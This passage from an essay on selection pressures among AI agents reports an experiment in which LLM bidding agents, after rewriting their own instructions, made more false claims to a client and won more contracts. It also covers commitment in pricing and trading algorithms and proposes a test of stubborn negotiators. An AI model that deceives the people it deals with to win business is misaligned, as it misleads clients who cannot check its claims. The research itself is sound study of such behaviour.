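Agents can also profit by sounding more capable than they are. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each agent knew its true abilities and costs, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent could reflect on it and rewrite its own instructions.

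When the instructions included nothing about deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent after the revision. All six also became more deceptive. GPT-5 made false claims in 78 percent of its turns, up from 64 percent.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as evolutionarily stable, but their experiment doesn't test this. The agents revised their instructions only once, and honest newcomers had no chance to invade a deceptive population. Even before the revision, at least 84 percent of sessions contained a falsehood. Agents that revised their instructions with a reminder to be honest could also do very well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract this way. These agents still made some false claims.

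Deception carried over to new situations better than honesty. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won every contract with a strategy it had developed when encouraged to deceive, and 67 percent with one it had developed when encouraged to be honest.

The client couldn't check the bidders' claims, so a false claim hurt a bidder only if it sounded implausible. Clients who kept records or demanded refunds might have selected for different behaviour. Agents that weren't encouraged to deceive recognized all of their false claims when asked, so in most cases the agents weren't overconfident. When encouraged to deceive, Gemini and Qwen failed to recognize about 30 percent of their false claims. That looks more like the self-deception Trivers described, though an agent might recognize a lie and still deny it.

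### Pricing and trading programs

A pricing program can commit its owner to a price by changing it infrequently. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that online retailers differ in how often they change their prices, and that these differences can raise prices even without collusion.

In the earlier example of price competition, both firms charge 25 and earn 225 if they set prices at the same time. Now suppose that firm 1 can change its price only once a week, while firm 2 responds within minutes. Firm 2's best response to a price of p₁ is 15 + 0.4p₁. Firm 1 knows this, so it charges 28.5, and firm 2 responds with 26.4. Firm 1 earns 233 and firm 2 earns 269.

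The slow firm gains by committing to a high price, which makes it less aggressive, but its fast rival gains more. Suppose many such firms meet in random pairs, and both charge 25 when they are the same type. Under payoff-monotonic selection, the slow type would then spread only until it made up about 16 percent of the population.

Learning errors can raise profits too, as in Berman and Heller's example of shops that underestimate how sensitive customers are to price. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji describe a related effect in simulated financial markets. A trading program that loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop placing large orders, even if they would be profitable on average. When several programs make this mistake, they compete less and earn more together.

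These programs don't need to know anything about each other's dispositions. In Kyle and Wang's market, by contrast, an overconfident trader places larger orders and gains because his rival expects this and trades less. Higher profits among trading programs therefore aren't enough to show that boldness works as a commitment. The programs' error also makes them more timid.

### The case for and against

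Competition would most plausibly favor stubborn agents where two agents bargain over a single price, deal with each other often, and can't easily change their instructions. Some AI agents concede heavily to a stubborn seller. Owners can make an agent stubborn with almost no effort, and developers who reward agents for profit during training may make them stubborn unintentionally. If many customers use the same model, its reputation could also spread faster than any one person's.

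However, warm agents earned more than dominant ones across all negotiations in the largest contest, and aggressive strategies usually lost ground in repeated play. An agent that bluffs may win the same concessions as a stubborn one and still be free to accept a good deal. Users may also prefer pleasant or cheap agents to the ones that earn the most. Present evidence gives more reason to expect agents that start with high demands and know when to concede than agents that never give way.

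None of these experiments varied an agent's disposition separately from what its opponents knew about it. A suitable test would use one model on both sides of short negotiations and make randomly chosen agents stubborn. Researchers would tell some opponents the truth about the agent, others nothing, and others something false. They would score failed negotiations as zero and include negotiations between two stubborn agents.

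If stubbornness works as a commitment, opponents should concede more when they believe an agent is stubborn, whether or not it is. A stubborn agent should also earn less when its opponents don't know it is stubborn. Researchers could then let each type's share of the population grow with its profits and see whether stubborn agents spread. To test overconfidence, they could repeat the experiment with agents that follow the same bargaining instructions but overestimate what their product is worth.
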